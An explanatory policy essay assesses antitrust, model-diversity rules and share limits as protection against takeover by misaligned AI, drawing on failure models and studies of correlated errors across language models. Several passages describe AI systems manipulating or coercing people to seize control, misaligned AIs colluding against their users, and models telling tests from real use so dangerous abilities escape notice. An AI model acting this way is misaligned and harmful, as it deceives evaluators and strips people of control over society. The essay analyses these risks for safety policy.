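# Antitrust and Model-Diversity Rules as AI Safety Policy

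## What the proposal is and what it assumes

Antitrust law, called competition law in most countries outside the United States, forbids companies from fixing prices, merging in ways that stifle competition or using a dominant position to shut out competitors. Its usual purpose is to protect customers. Some people who worry about AI safety think that, as AI systems take over more of the economy's work, the law might also keep that work divided among many separately owned and separately built systems. This division, known as fragmentation, is meant to prevent any single system from controlling enough of the economy to do without people. Two newer instruments would serve the same purpose. Model-diversity rules require organisations to use different AI models for a given function, and share limits cap how much of a market or sector one company may serve.

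The proposal is concerned with misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would not accept. People have leverage over such a system as long as it needs them to keep it running. The fear is that automation will end that dependence and remove their leverage.

### How an AI could stop needing people

AI systems depend on people to make their chips, maintain their data centres and repair the power stations that supply them. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, described a milestone at which this dependence would end. A population of AIs would be "self-sufficient" if the AIs and their machines could go on making copies of themselves indefinitely after every human died. They would need robots to maintain the power plants and data centres. They would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers,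 etch the wafers into chips, build new power sources, and find substitutes for whatever ran short. AI systems clearly lacked these abilities when Cotra wrote.

AIs could gain control of any of this without using force. Cotra expects that once AIs can handle every step of their own production, AI companies, chip factories and equipment makers will race to automate, because automation is faster and cheaper. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes the same process across the whole economy, where a series of small, sensible-looking decisions to save time or money makes it impossible to remove AI from essential infrastructure without risking collapse. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues add that replacing human labour and thought can weaken the means by which people steer institutions, such as voting and consumer choice. Either process could end in takeover,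 in which humans lose control of society's main decisions to one or more AI systems.

No one knows how soon AI could become self-sufficient, and forecasts differ widely. In the debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra said it was more likely than not within ten years, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee gave a median of 50 years and less than a 10% chance within 20. Lee pointed to robot hands, repair costs and tacit knowledge. He argued that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra answered that companies will train AIs on that knowledge because it is profitable. The difference matters for a policy that works through legislatures and courts, which would have enough time to act on Lee's forecast.

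Suppose one AI system ran the power stations, the chip factories and the robots that maintain both. If it turned out to be misaligned, people would have little to bargain with, and switching it off would stop everything at once. If several companies' unrelated systems shared the work, a misaligned one would still need electricity and chips from systems that did not share its aims, and people could switch it off and give its work to a rival. Replacing it this way requires rivals within each sector. If one company's AI ran all the power stations and another's ran all the chip factories, each would need the other, but neither would have a ready replacement.

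The phrase "many systems" does not specify a number. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, Beren (2026) distinguishes a world with one dominant AI from an "AI-oligopoly" of a few competitors and from a fully diluted world of almost countless AIs. Training a leading model now costs billions of dollars, so the law could more plausibly preserve an oligopoly than create the diluted world.

### The industry and the three instruments

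A foundation model is a large AI model that its developer trains once, at great expense, and that many products then build on. Narechania and Sitaraman (2023), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, place it third of four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. In 2023, for example, the application ChatGPT used the model GPT-4, which ran in Microsoft's cloud on chips that Nvidia designed and the Taiwanese company TSMC made. A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the best current level. A provider is any company that supplies models to others, whether or not it trained them.

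Customers can use most leading models only through the provider's own servers, so the provider can monitor their use and cut it off. With an open-weight model, anyone can download and run the parameters, which are the numbers set during training, so dozens of providers can serve the same model. A market may therefore appear to be split among many companies while every customer relies on one model, a condition known as monoculture. This is the main reason for having more than one policy instrument.

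Competition law acts on companies. In 2024, a US court found that Google had monopolised the market for general search. ProMarket, a website on competition policy, noted that the same judge saw Google's rush to add AI to its search engine as a response to competition, and argued that no firm yet dominated AI. Such cases start after the conduct and take years. Narechania and Sitaraman therefore expect antitrust suits to be too slow for AI and prefer rules set in advance, such as "structural separation", which bars a firm in one layer of the AI industry from owning businesses in another.

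A model-diversity rule applies to the models themselves. The blog post *AI in Government* (prue, 2025) proposes that government agencies use a range of AI systems, with the strictest standards for architectural diversity in national security, the courts and essential infrastructure. The precedent is a Pentagon policy from the 1960s to the 1980s that required at least two factories to be able to make each critical electronic part. In 2003, computer-security researchers made a similar case against relying on Microsoft's software.

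Few proposals for share limits include actual numbers. Delegation Risk Framework's *Regulatory Approaches*, an unsigned web page, offers sample ceilings on dependence on any one provider: 30% in critical infrastructure, 35% in healthcare and 40% in finance. It gives no derivation for these figures, so they are best read as examples of the form such a law might take. The page also acknowledges that a regulator would have to decide whether partners such as Microsoft and OpenAI count as one provider, and that a company near the ceiling might split itself in two on paper.

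### Four reasons to want many systems

People who favour fragmentation want different things from it, and a rule that delivers one of them may do nothing for another.

The traditional goal of antitrust is lower prices and better products. Narechania and Sitaraman warn that a dominant model provider could overcharge developers who build on its model, favour its own applications or copy theirs. The economists Korinek and Vipra (2024) make a related case for competition policy, and add that concentration in a market for far more capable AI could lead to an unprecedented accumulation of power.

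Resilience to outages and shared errors is a separate concern. Narechania and Sitaraman imagine a pandemic in which a single diagnostic model with a hidden flaw is used everywhere. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues more generally that a handful of similar models will make the same mistakes, whereas the mistakes of many human decision-makers are scattered. Its example is a run of failures on Amazon's storefront in March 2026, after the company had made its own coding agent mandatory for most engineers. Internal documents tied the incident to AI-assisted changes, though Amazon publicly disputed that its AI tools were at fault. The case is weak evidence because it involves one company and the cause is disputed. The proposals from prue and the Delegation Risk Framework both rest mainly on resilience.

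Many writers care most about political power. Sitaraman, in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, warns of firms strong enough to skew government in their favour. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, objects to a few private companies deciding who may work at the frontier, and wants a well-funded public research commons. Naam, in *Two AI futures to choose from*, prefers a "Plural" world of many AIs to a "Singleton" because concentrated human power caused some of the worst catastrophes of the last century. He supports fragmentation but rejects the safety case for it, because he regards the fear of runaway AI as largely hypothetical.

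Protection against takeover by an AI is the goal most directly related to AI safety, but far fewer texts state it. One that does is *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*, by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It proposes that several non-profit laboratories would work on defences against rogue autonomous AIs, with no single point of failure and no excessive concentration of power. In a statement to the US Senate, Bengio named concentrated power as a common risk factor, including power held by "a single very capable AI". The forum post *Resilience via fragmented power* considers a kind of AI police that lets other AIs exist as long as none accumulates too much power.

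Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2025) give the most developed version of the proposal in *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*. They argue that perfect alignment is mathematically impossible and that society should instead cultivate competing AIs with different goals, so that none "dominates destructively". To test the idea, they had models including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama and Grok debate provocative questions about humanity and the environment, and had a human and two small open models try to change the others' positions. According to King's College London's summary (2026), the commercial models resisted harmful positions, but the same rigidity would make them harder to correct if they were already misaligned. The open models shifted more easily and produced a wider range of views. Because the experiment only examined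 opinions in a staged conversation, it doesn't show whether one AI would stop another from taking over a power grid.

Writers who propose detailed legal tools argue mostly from prices, resilience and democracy, while those who fear takeover mostly propose something other than antitrust. The safety case for antitrust applies the first group's tools to the second group's concern, and whether those tools address that concern needs checking. For example, if ten providers sold access to the same open-weight model, customers would get low prices and commercial power would be spread out, but any hidden aim in the model would be present in all ten services.

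### Hanson's economy of many firms

*How lumpy AI services?*, by the economist Robin Hanson (2019), is an early source of the optimistic view. Hanson recalls that Marx and Engels expected capitalism to end in a few monopolists running everything. This did not happen, because size has disadvantages. A firm does better to make something itself when the work needs tight coordination with its main decisions or when a contract with an outsider would be hard to write, and to buy it otherwise. Hanson expects the same forces to act on AI, so that separate firms would supply many specialised services, each with a task so narrow that taking over the world would not be a sensible way to do it. He wrote in support of a report by the engineer Eric Drexler, who had argued for building advanced AI as a collection of such services.

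Hanson knew the main objection, that efficiency might favour large "lumps", single systems that do a wide range of tasks better than many narrow ones could. Foundation models look much like lumps. Narechania and Sitaraman think that in some fields, perhaps in many, the cost of data and computing will leave only one or a few foundation models for each class of application. An economy can then have thousands of firms that all rely on the same model. Hanson's argument is also a forecast about what markets will do without intervention, so the law has little to add unless that forecast is wrong.

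### The safety argument in six premises

Stated in full, the argument that fragmentation protects people from takeover runs as follows.

1. Some advanced AIs may be misaligned.
2. A takeover needs control of a large part of the economy, or the help of other AIs.
3. Separately built systems do not all fail together.
4. They would not combine against people.
5. Law can keep them separate at a bearable cost.
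6. Doing so does not make each system more dangerous.

Premise 1 is modest because it requires only a real possibility. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), finds that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. The impossibility proof of Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues adds less support than it appears to, because showing that no method can guarantee the behaviour of every possible system does not establish how likely a particular system is to be misaligned.

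Forecasters dispute premise 2. Cotra thinks AIs could plausibly take and keep control while still relying on people for key physical tasks, by manipulating or coercing them. She also considers a route in which a superintelligent system in a data centre directs laboratory work to develop tiny self-replicating machines, and so never needs a large share of the existing economy.

The mathematical argument depends mostly on premise 3. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues reason that the chance of all agents turning harmful at once falls exponentially as their number grows, if the agents are independent and have unrelated objectives. If each of *n* systems has a probability *p* of being misaligned, the chance that all of them are is *pⁿ*. With five systems and *p* at one in ten, that is one in 100,000. But if there is also a probability *c* of a shared flaw that misaligns every system, the chance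 becomes *c* + (1 − *c*)*pⁿ*, which cannot fall below *c* however many systems there are. If *c* is one in fifty, the five systems are about 2,000 times as likely to all be misaligned as the simple formula implies. Gradient Institute (2026), an Australian research organisation, gives a reason to take shared flaws seriously. Models trained with similar data and techniques tend to share blind spots, so systems built on different models can still form a monoculture.

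By the same arithmetic, the chance that at least one system is misaligned rises from 10% with one system to about 41% with five independent ones. Fragmentation makes misaligned AIs more numerous but smaller, which is an improvement only if a small one cannot take over alone, so premise 3 depends on premise 2.

The proposal also relies on premise 4. Misaligned systems with different aims might still gain by working together against the people they serve, and AIs that trade with one another all day would have many chances to do so. Competition law punishes cartels, but it was written for firms and their managers.

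On premise 5, economists and lawyers disagree about whether the industry tends towards concentration. Korinek and Vipra find economies of scale and scope that may push it that way, in which case the law would be working against market forces. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, deny that one firm can serve the AI market more cheaply than several. This helps the case for fragmentation, but they also think that some market power funds innovation and that breaking it up could raise prices and lower quality in the long run.

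Premise 6 concerns developers' conduct. AI Impacts' *Horizontal and Vertical Integration* notes that a completely integrated industry would have no race between developers, but everything would depend on the caution of a single actor. Rivals may cut corners on safety to keep up with one another. They may also hesitate to cooperate on safety because they fear antitrust liability. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) reports that frontier developers already have this fear about joint safety work.

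## How to measure concentration and independence

The safety argument depends on having separately built systems that do not all fail together. A law based on this argument would have to define "separate", and people who call for diversity in AI mean at least four things by "diversity". Some want many owners, so that no company controls most of the supply. Others want many models, each with its own trained parameters. A stricter demand is for many lineages. A model's lineage is the base model, training data and teacher models from which it descends, and two models with different names can share most of it. The fourth meaning is different failure behaviour, so that the systems fail on different occasions. Premise 3 is about failure behaviour. Owners, models and lineages are easier to count, but they matter to that premise only as rough guides to how systems fail.

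### Four hard cases

A regulator could easily meet cases where some of the four meanings apply and others don't. Two of the cases below involve distillation and fine-tuning, which are common ways of making a new model from an old one. Distillation trains a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model called the teacher. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further for a particular job.

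| Case | Owners | Models | Lineages | Would they fail together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten firms rent one model | Ten sellers, one supplier | 1 | 1 | Yes, for any flaw in the model |
| One firm runs five unrelated models | 1 | 5 | 5 | Mainly through the firm itself |
| Two rivals distil their models from one teacher | 2 | 2 | 1 | Wherever both inherited the teacher's flaws |
| One model is fine-tuned for fifty industries | 1 | 1 or 50 | 1 | Wherever a flaw survives the fine-tuning |

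The ten firms pose the same problem as the ten providers of one open-weight model described earlier. A competition authority would call the firm with five unrelated models a monopolist, but a hidden aim in one of those models would not necessarily be present in the other four. The five models do share the same management, which could misuse all of them, and perhaps the same passwords.

The two rivals look independent on a company register, so a regulator would need their training records to find out that they share the same teacher model. In the fifty industries, the result depends on whether each fine-tuned version counts as a new model. If it does, one provider could satisfy a model-diversity rule with fifty versions of the same base model.

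In reliability engineering, Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* distinguishes the root cause, which explains why one item failed, from the coupling factor, which explains why the same cause affected several. Typical coupling factors include shared design, software, maintenance staff, procedures and location. A common owner, model or lineage is therefore only one of many coupling factors. Two models with different owners and lineages will still both stop if the data centre they share loses power.

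### Counting owners

The standard measure of market concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI. To calculate it, square each firm's percentage share of the market and add up the squares. For four providers with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%:

HHI = 40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

A monopoly scores 10,000 on the index, and a market of *n* equal-sized firms scores 10,000/*n*. Dividing 10,000 by a market's score therefore gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same concentration, about 3.3 here.

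The US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the 2023 merger guidelines, calls a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. It presumes that a merger is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 to a level above 1,800, though the companies can rebut the presumption. The rise is twice the product of the two firms' percentage shares, so a merger of providers with 20% and 10% of the market would add 400. Even a market split equally among five AI providers would score 2,000 and count as highly concentrated. The law firm Covington's *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2025) reports that the Trump administration kept the guidelines, but says it was too early to tell how far they would change the courts' analysis.

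The index depends heavily on which market the regulator chooses. If the ten firms renting one model are of equal size, the market for their services scores 1,000, while the market for the underlying model scores 10,000. Similarly, if four equal sectors of the economy each depend entirely on a different provider, the index is 2,500 for the whole economy but 10,000 within each sector.

Even when the market is defined correctly, the index does not measure lineage or failure. Suppose that the providers with 40% and 20% distilled their models from the same teacher. Grouped by lineage, the shares become 60%, 30% and 10%, and the index rises from 3,000 to 4,600, the same as for about 2.2 lineages of equal size. If all four providers had used the same teacher, the index would be 10,000 by lineage but still 3,000 by owner. Counting by owner can also overstate concentration. One firm that divides its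 work equally among five unrelated models scores 10,000 by owner and 2,000 by model.

A regulator could calculate a concentration index by model lineage alongside the usual one. It would first have to decide how much common ancestry makes two models one lineage, which is difficult because most large language models were trained on much of the same public web text.

### Why many firms may choose one model

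A market with many owners can become a monoculture without any merger, because each firm may have good reason to use the model its rivals use. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models this problem formally. In its model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or buy a ranking from the same vendor. The vendor's algorithm is more accurate than either human, but if both firms buy from the vendor, they get the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

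They prove that, for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm will choose whatever the other does, even though the two hires would have been better on average if both firms had kept their human evaluators. The theorem requires two conditions. First, when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice on either list must be better on average than the second choice on that list. A firm that hires second then gains from using a new ranking, because the runner-up on the first firm's list is subject to the same errors as the first pick. Second, the second firm must do better when the first has chosen less accurately, since better candidates remain.

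The proof starts with an algorithm no more accurate than a human and raises its accuracy until a firm whose rival uses it would do equally well with the algorithm or a human. At that point, the gain in accuracy exactly offsets the loss of independence. But the rival's switch to the algorithm also leaves worse candidates for whichever firm hires second, a harm the rival ignored when it switched. Both firms would therefore do better, on average, if neither used the algorithm.

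This result requires no bug or outside shock, so diversity can be worth more to everyone together than to any firm that has to choose it. The loss disappears when the algorithm is nearly perfect, because the same list would then lead both firms to the best candidates. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the total welfare a hiring market can lose when selfish firms use the same advice, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to gravely threaten overall welfare in such markets. The ordinary economic case for requiring firms to use different algorithms may therefore be modest. But these economic models concern poor hires, and a flaw that turned every system against its users would do far more harm.

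### Failures with a shared cause

Nuclear and aerospace engineers have long had to ask how much protection a backup gives if whatever broke the first system might also break the second. They call this a common-cause failure, and the simplest way to calculate its effect is the beta-factor model. Suppose that each of two systems fails with probability *p*, and that a fraction *β* of those failures comes from causes that disable both. A shared cause then strikes with probability *βp*, and each system fails for reasons of its own with probability (1 − *β*)*p*. For small probabilities, the chance that both fail is close to:

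*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)²

With *p* at 0.01, the chance of a double failure is 0.0001 if *β* is zero. If *β* is 0.1, meaning a tenth of failures have shared causes, the chance is about 11 times as high, at 0.0011. If *β* is 0.6, it is about 0.0060. With *β* at 0.1, adding a third system only lowers the chance that every system fails from 0.00108 to 0.00100. Shared flaws set this floor, which Jones (2025) treats as a general limit on what backups can achieve in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*.

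The effect is larger with many layers. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together once in ten cases, which is no better than a single technique. Putting *β* = 0.1 into the beta-factor model gives about one in 100, so even a small common element removes nearly all of the apparent protection.

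Engineers have rough estimates of *β* for their own equipment. Jones puts common causes at typically a tenth of all failures. Rausand describes a checklist of about 40 questions in the industrial safety standard IEC 61508, which yields values from 0.5% to 5% for the computing parts of a safety system and from 1% to 10% for sensors and for final elements such as valves. These numbers don't transfer to AI, where the coupling factors are different and possibly much stronger. The value of 0.6 above is only an example. Gradient Institute cites a finding that language models agreed about 60% of the time when both were wrong, but that figure is not an estimate of *β*, because it covers only cases in which both models have already failed.

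Experience with nuclear reactors suggests that components with different labels may not be independent. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) handbook *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025) warns that a different manufacturer does not necessarily mean a different design. At the Sequoyah plant in 1998, pumps driven by electric motors and by turbines failed from a common cause because both had problems with their packing, the material that seals a pump's shaft. But physical and organisational separation does seem to help. In a preliminary NRC review of 341 common-cause events between 1989 and 2021, only about 10% involved similar components in different reactor units.

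The beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause disables either every system or none. If three of five AI models had the same teacher model, a flaw in the teacher might disable only those three. The beta-factor model can't represent that case. The NRC's risk models use a more detailed method, the alpha-factor model, which separately estimates how often a failure event affects exactly one component, exactly two, and so on.

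Rausand raises another difficulty, which is that the calculation holds *p* fixed, so a lower *β* automatically means more independent failures. In practice, a diversity rule could also change *p*. Suppose a rule cut *β* from 0.1 to 0.02 but pushed organisations towards weaker models that each failed 3% of the time instead of 1%. The chance of both failing would rise from about 0.0011 to about 0.0015. A regulator therefore has to consider the second model's quality as well as its difference from the first.

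### Measuring overlap in AI models

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) defines a direct measure of shared failure among AI models, called "conjunctive error", as the probability that all the models in a group give the wrong answer on the same input. The paper studies simple yes-or-no classifiers and identifies two sources of shared errors. One is training data that lack something the models needed. If a lender's data contain no members of a small group of creditworthy people, every model trained on those data may reject them, however many times the lender repeats the training. The other source is random choices made during training, which can cause errors even when the data are adequate. In that case, a second run may well get the answer right.

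If a single model has a 20% chance of error on some input, three models trained on independent data will all be wrong 0.8% of the time. Three models trained on the same data could all be wrong between 0.8% and 20% of the time, depending on where the errors come from. Cohen and colleagues prove that some learning methods produce usefully different models from one dataset, but that in the worst case only more data will help. A rule that made companies train separately on the same data might therefore remove some shared failures but not others.

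This measure requires someone to know the right answer. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) uses the term "monoculture collapse" for cases in which AI agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs. Gradient Institute points out that such a failure can look exactly like successful checking, because every agent reaches the same confident conclusion. The problem is worse for misalignment, because testers have no answer key for a model's hidden aims as they do for an exam.

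### How many systems must fail before harm follows

The value of diversity also depends on what kind of failure would be disastrous. The table below compares one system, or five identical copies of it, with five different systems, when each system has a 10% chance of being misaligned. In the middle column, a shared cause misaligns all five with probability 0.01, and otherwise each becomes misaligned independently with probability 0.09.

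| Harm follows if | One system, or five identical copies | Five systems, a tenth of failures shared | Five independent systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| All are misaligned | 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.00001 |
| At least three of five are misaligned | 0.1 | 0.016 | 0.0086 |
| At least one is misaligned | 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.41 |

The top row fits a disaster that happens only when people have no trustworthy system left to switch to. Diversity helps greatly in this case, although a modest shared cause makes the result 1,000 times worse than it would be with independent failures. The middle row fits a critical service in which five systems vote on each action and the majority decides. The bottom row fits a disaster that one misaligned system could cause alone, for example by designing a devastating weapon. Five systems are about four times as dangerous as one in this case, and shared causes slightly reduce the danger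 by making the failures coincide.

The same five providers can belong in different rows depending on how they divide the work. They belong in the top row if all five compete in every sector, but in the bottom row if each runs an essential sector alone.

Fragmentation does not change the average share of work done by misaligned systems. If each system has a 10% chance of being misaligned, then with one system there is a 10% chance that a misaligned system does all the work. With five equal systems, an average of half a system is misaligned, which again accounts for 10% of the work. Fragmentation replaces a rare total failure with frequent partial ones. This is better only if misaligned control of the whole economy is more than five times as bad as misaligned control of a fifth of it.

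All these inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured the probability that a frontier model is misaligned, let alone the fraction of that probability that comes from shared causes. The formulas also leave out cascades, in which one failure shifts its load to neighbouring systems and overloads them. This might happen if a regulator switched off a large provider and all its customers moved to a rival on the same day. Nor do the formulas account for the possibility that misaligned AIs, unlike broken pumps, might seek each other out and cooperate.

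## Whether models from different developers make the same mistakes

Software engineers tested whether separately built systems make the same mistakes long before anyone could test this on AI. In N-version programming, several teams independently write the same program, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. This should make the software very reliable, provided that the versions fail on different inputs.

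In 1986, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether independently written programs fail on the same inputs. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides, from radar readings, whether to launch an interceptor missile. After each program had passed 200 trial cases, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs. Programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) attributes this to people with similar training making similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem.

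Independently written programs can fail together more often than chance would predict, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose two programs each fail on 1% of inputs. If every input is equally hard, both fail on 0.01% of them. If all the failures fall in the hardest tenth of inputs, where each program fails 10% of the time, both fail on 0.1%, or ten times as many. In general, the chance that both fail is the product of their average failure rates plus a covariance, which is positive when inputs that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other. Ghanem argues that AI models trained on the same material have an even larger covariance, because they also learn similar patterns of what is normal.

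### The 1986 test with AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with coding agents instead of students. A coding agent is software that lets a language model write, run and correct code. They gave the original missile specification to five agents, which ran 23 models between them, and had each model write one program in each of three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 trial cases and were then tested on the million random inputs.

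More than half of the 48 programs never failed. But on 429 inputs, at least two programs failed. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened on about 115 inputs. Most of the failures came from two of the specification's fifteen conditions, which require the program to determine whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

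Changing the agent, which in most cases also meant changing the developer, reduced identical failures only slightly. Among pairs of faulty programs from the same agent, 65% failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of pairs from different agents. The experiment used one partly ambiguous specification and one program per combination of agent, model and language, so another task could give quite different figures.

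### What the 60% figure means

The largest study of shared errors is Kim, Garg and colleagues' *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). They used the published answers of 349 models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard, and of 71 models to about 14,000 questions on another, HELM. They also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs.

When two models both got a HELM question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. On the other leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

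The 60% figure is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It doesn't measure how often they fail together and, as noted earlier, it is not the *β* of the beta-factor model. If two models each miss 10% of questions and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of questions and share a wrong answer on 0.6%. If they miss exactly the same questions, both are wrong on 10% and share a wrong answer on 6%. The agreement rate is 60% in both cases. It matters mainly where people use a second model to catch the first one's errors, because identical wrong answers produce no disagreement to alert them.

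Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which 20 firms each picked a model at random to rank applicants for the same job, then interviewed their top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview from any firm, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random. Some of the gap is legitimate, since good rankings should agree about unsuitable applicants, but the result shows that 20 separate choices of model may add little variety.

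Shared errors also appear outside multiple-choice tests. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research with other questions, so the size of the gap between models and humans is uncertain.

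### Whether better models err more alike

Kim and colleagues also looked for what makes two models agree on wrong answers. Having the same developer raised agreement by 2 percentage points on HELM and by 7 on the other leaderboard, where a shared base architecture added another 8. More accurate models also agreed more. On HELM, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two average ones, a much larger effect than having the same developer. On the other leaderboard, the difference was about 5 points.

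*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. The study sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its own group, using a measure that subtracts the agreement two accurate models would reach by chance. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. This trend would make a diversity rule less effective, because organisations want to use the best models.

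Later work on programming suggests the opposite. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 contest problems in five programming languages. Different models failed the same tests far more often than they would by chance, especially on extreme inputs such as the largest size a problem allows. But the stronger models' failures were more distinctive than those of the weaker models, which resembled each other. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a similar pattern across 62 tasks, where the deviation scores of the worst-performing models had an average correlation of 0.90.

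The claim that better models make more similar mistakes is therefore well supported for multiple-choice questions and doubtful elsewhere. The format may partly explain this. A strong model rarely misses a multiple-choice question for lack of knowledge, so more of its remaining errors may come from options that would tempt any reader or from mistakes in the answer key. A program can go wrong in many more ways. The models in the two 2025 studies and in Nogueira's are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so the trend could have changed in either direction.

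### When every model fails at once

Most of these studies compare models two at a time. Safety policymakers have to consider whether any good system would be left, which depends on the whole group and cannot be determined from figures for pairs.

The rate at which each pair of models fails together does not determine how often three models all fail together. Suppose three models answer four equally common kinds of question. In one case, all three miss the first kind, and each model alone misses a different one of the other kinds. In another case, no model misses the first kind, and each pair misses a different one of the other kinds. In both cases, each model is wrong on 50% of questions and each pair is wrong together on 25%, but all three fail together on 25% of questions in the first case and on none in the second.

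Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured the failure of the whole group directly. It sets a "co-failure ceiling": if a system works by choosing among its members' answers, it must be wrong whenever they are all wrong. Chen gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%, so no vote or automatic choice among them could have scored above 94.8%. A statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. (Chen calls the all-wrong rate β, but it is a different quantity from the beta factor.)

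The gap between prediction and result grew with the number of models, as one would expect if every model gets the same few questions wrong for a common reason, like the shared flaw *c* in the formula given with the six premises.

With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Grading errors may also have inflated the count, since an automatic grader that rejected a correct answer for its format could make all 67 models look wrong at once. The best single model scored only 83.6%, which is low for leading models on this test. Chen had already corrected one faulty grader and acknowledges that the results are sensitive to how the program extracts answers. The finding did recur on programming problems, which were graded by running the models' code. There, 18 models all failed the same 5 of 63 problems.

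Chen also showed that multiple-choice tests can hide joint failure. When 79 graduate-level science questions came with options, at least one model got each question right. When Chen removed the options and had five models judge the written answers, there were 10 questions that no model got right. In a large group, some model will usually pick the right letter by luck. Work in a power station or a hospital rarely comes with options, so the written version is probably the better guide to how often models would fail together there.

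*ClinEdge* (2026) reports that seven AI systems all failed the same 11 of 32 real patient cases. The systems' pass-or-fail results matched 74% of the time, compared with the 67% expected if they failed independently. That difference is modest. The cases were also unusual, so joint failure would be less common in routine care.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses the loss as a number of independent votes. If *k* models have errors with an average correlation of *φ*, their votes are worth about:

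*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

Kohli had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between the models' errors (*φ*) was 0.39, which makes nine votes equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only 1/*φ*, or about 2.6, independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 5.1% of the items, and when they were unanimous they were wrong about one time in eleven. The items were unusually open to dispute, because the "correct" answer was the majority view of 100 people and a third of the sample came from the items on which those people disagreed most. A panel's votes would probably count for more on questions of plain fact.

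### Why counting providers misleads

The evidence that models from different companies are reliably different is weak, so a regulator may not be able to measure diversity by counting companies. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model, text-unicorn, and one from the company Writer, palmyra-x-v3, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed. The researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates, found that models from the same family were no more alike in their errors than models from different families. An audit suggested that mistakes in the answer key explained little of the similarity.

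*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) separates the effect of changing the model from that of changing the vendor. When two copies of one model worked on the same tasks, both failed on 90% of the tasks where at least one failed. Replacing one copy with a different model reduced this overlap in all six comparisons. Choosing the replacement from a different vendor did not measurably reduce it further. But the replacement was also weaker, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of a different way of working from that of lower skill.

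Ghanem's list of what models can share helps explain these results. Two models may have overlapping training data, a common base or teacher model, similar safety training, or the same tools and instructions. Buying from a second vendor changes the training procedure and perhaps the base model, but the two vendors' models usually still share much of their training data because developers draw on the same public text and code.

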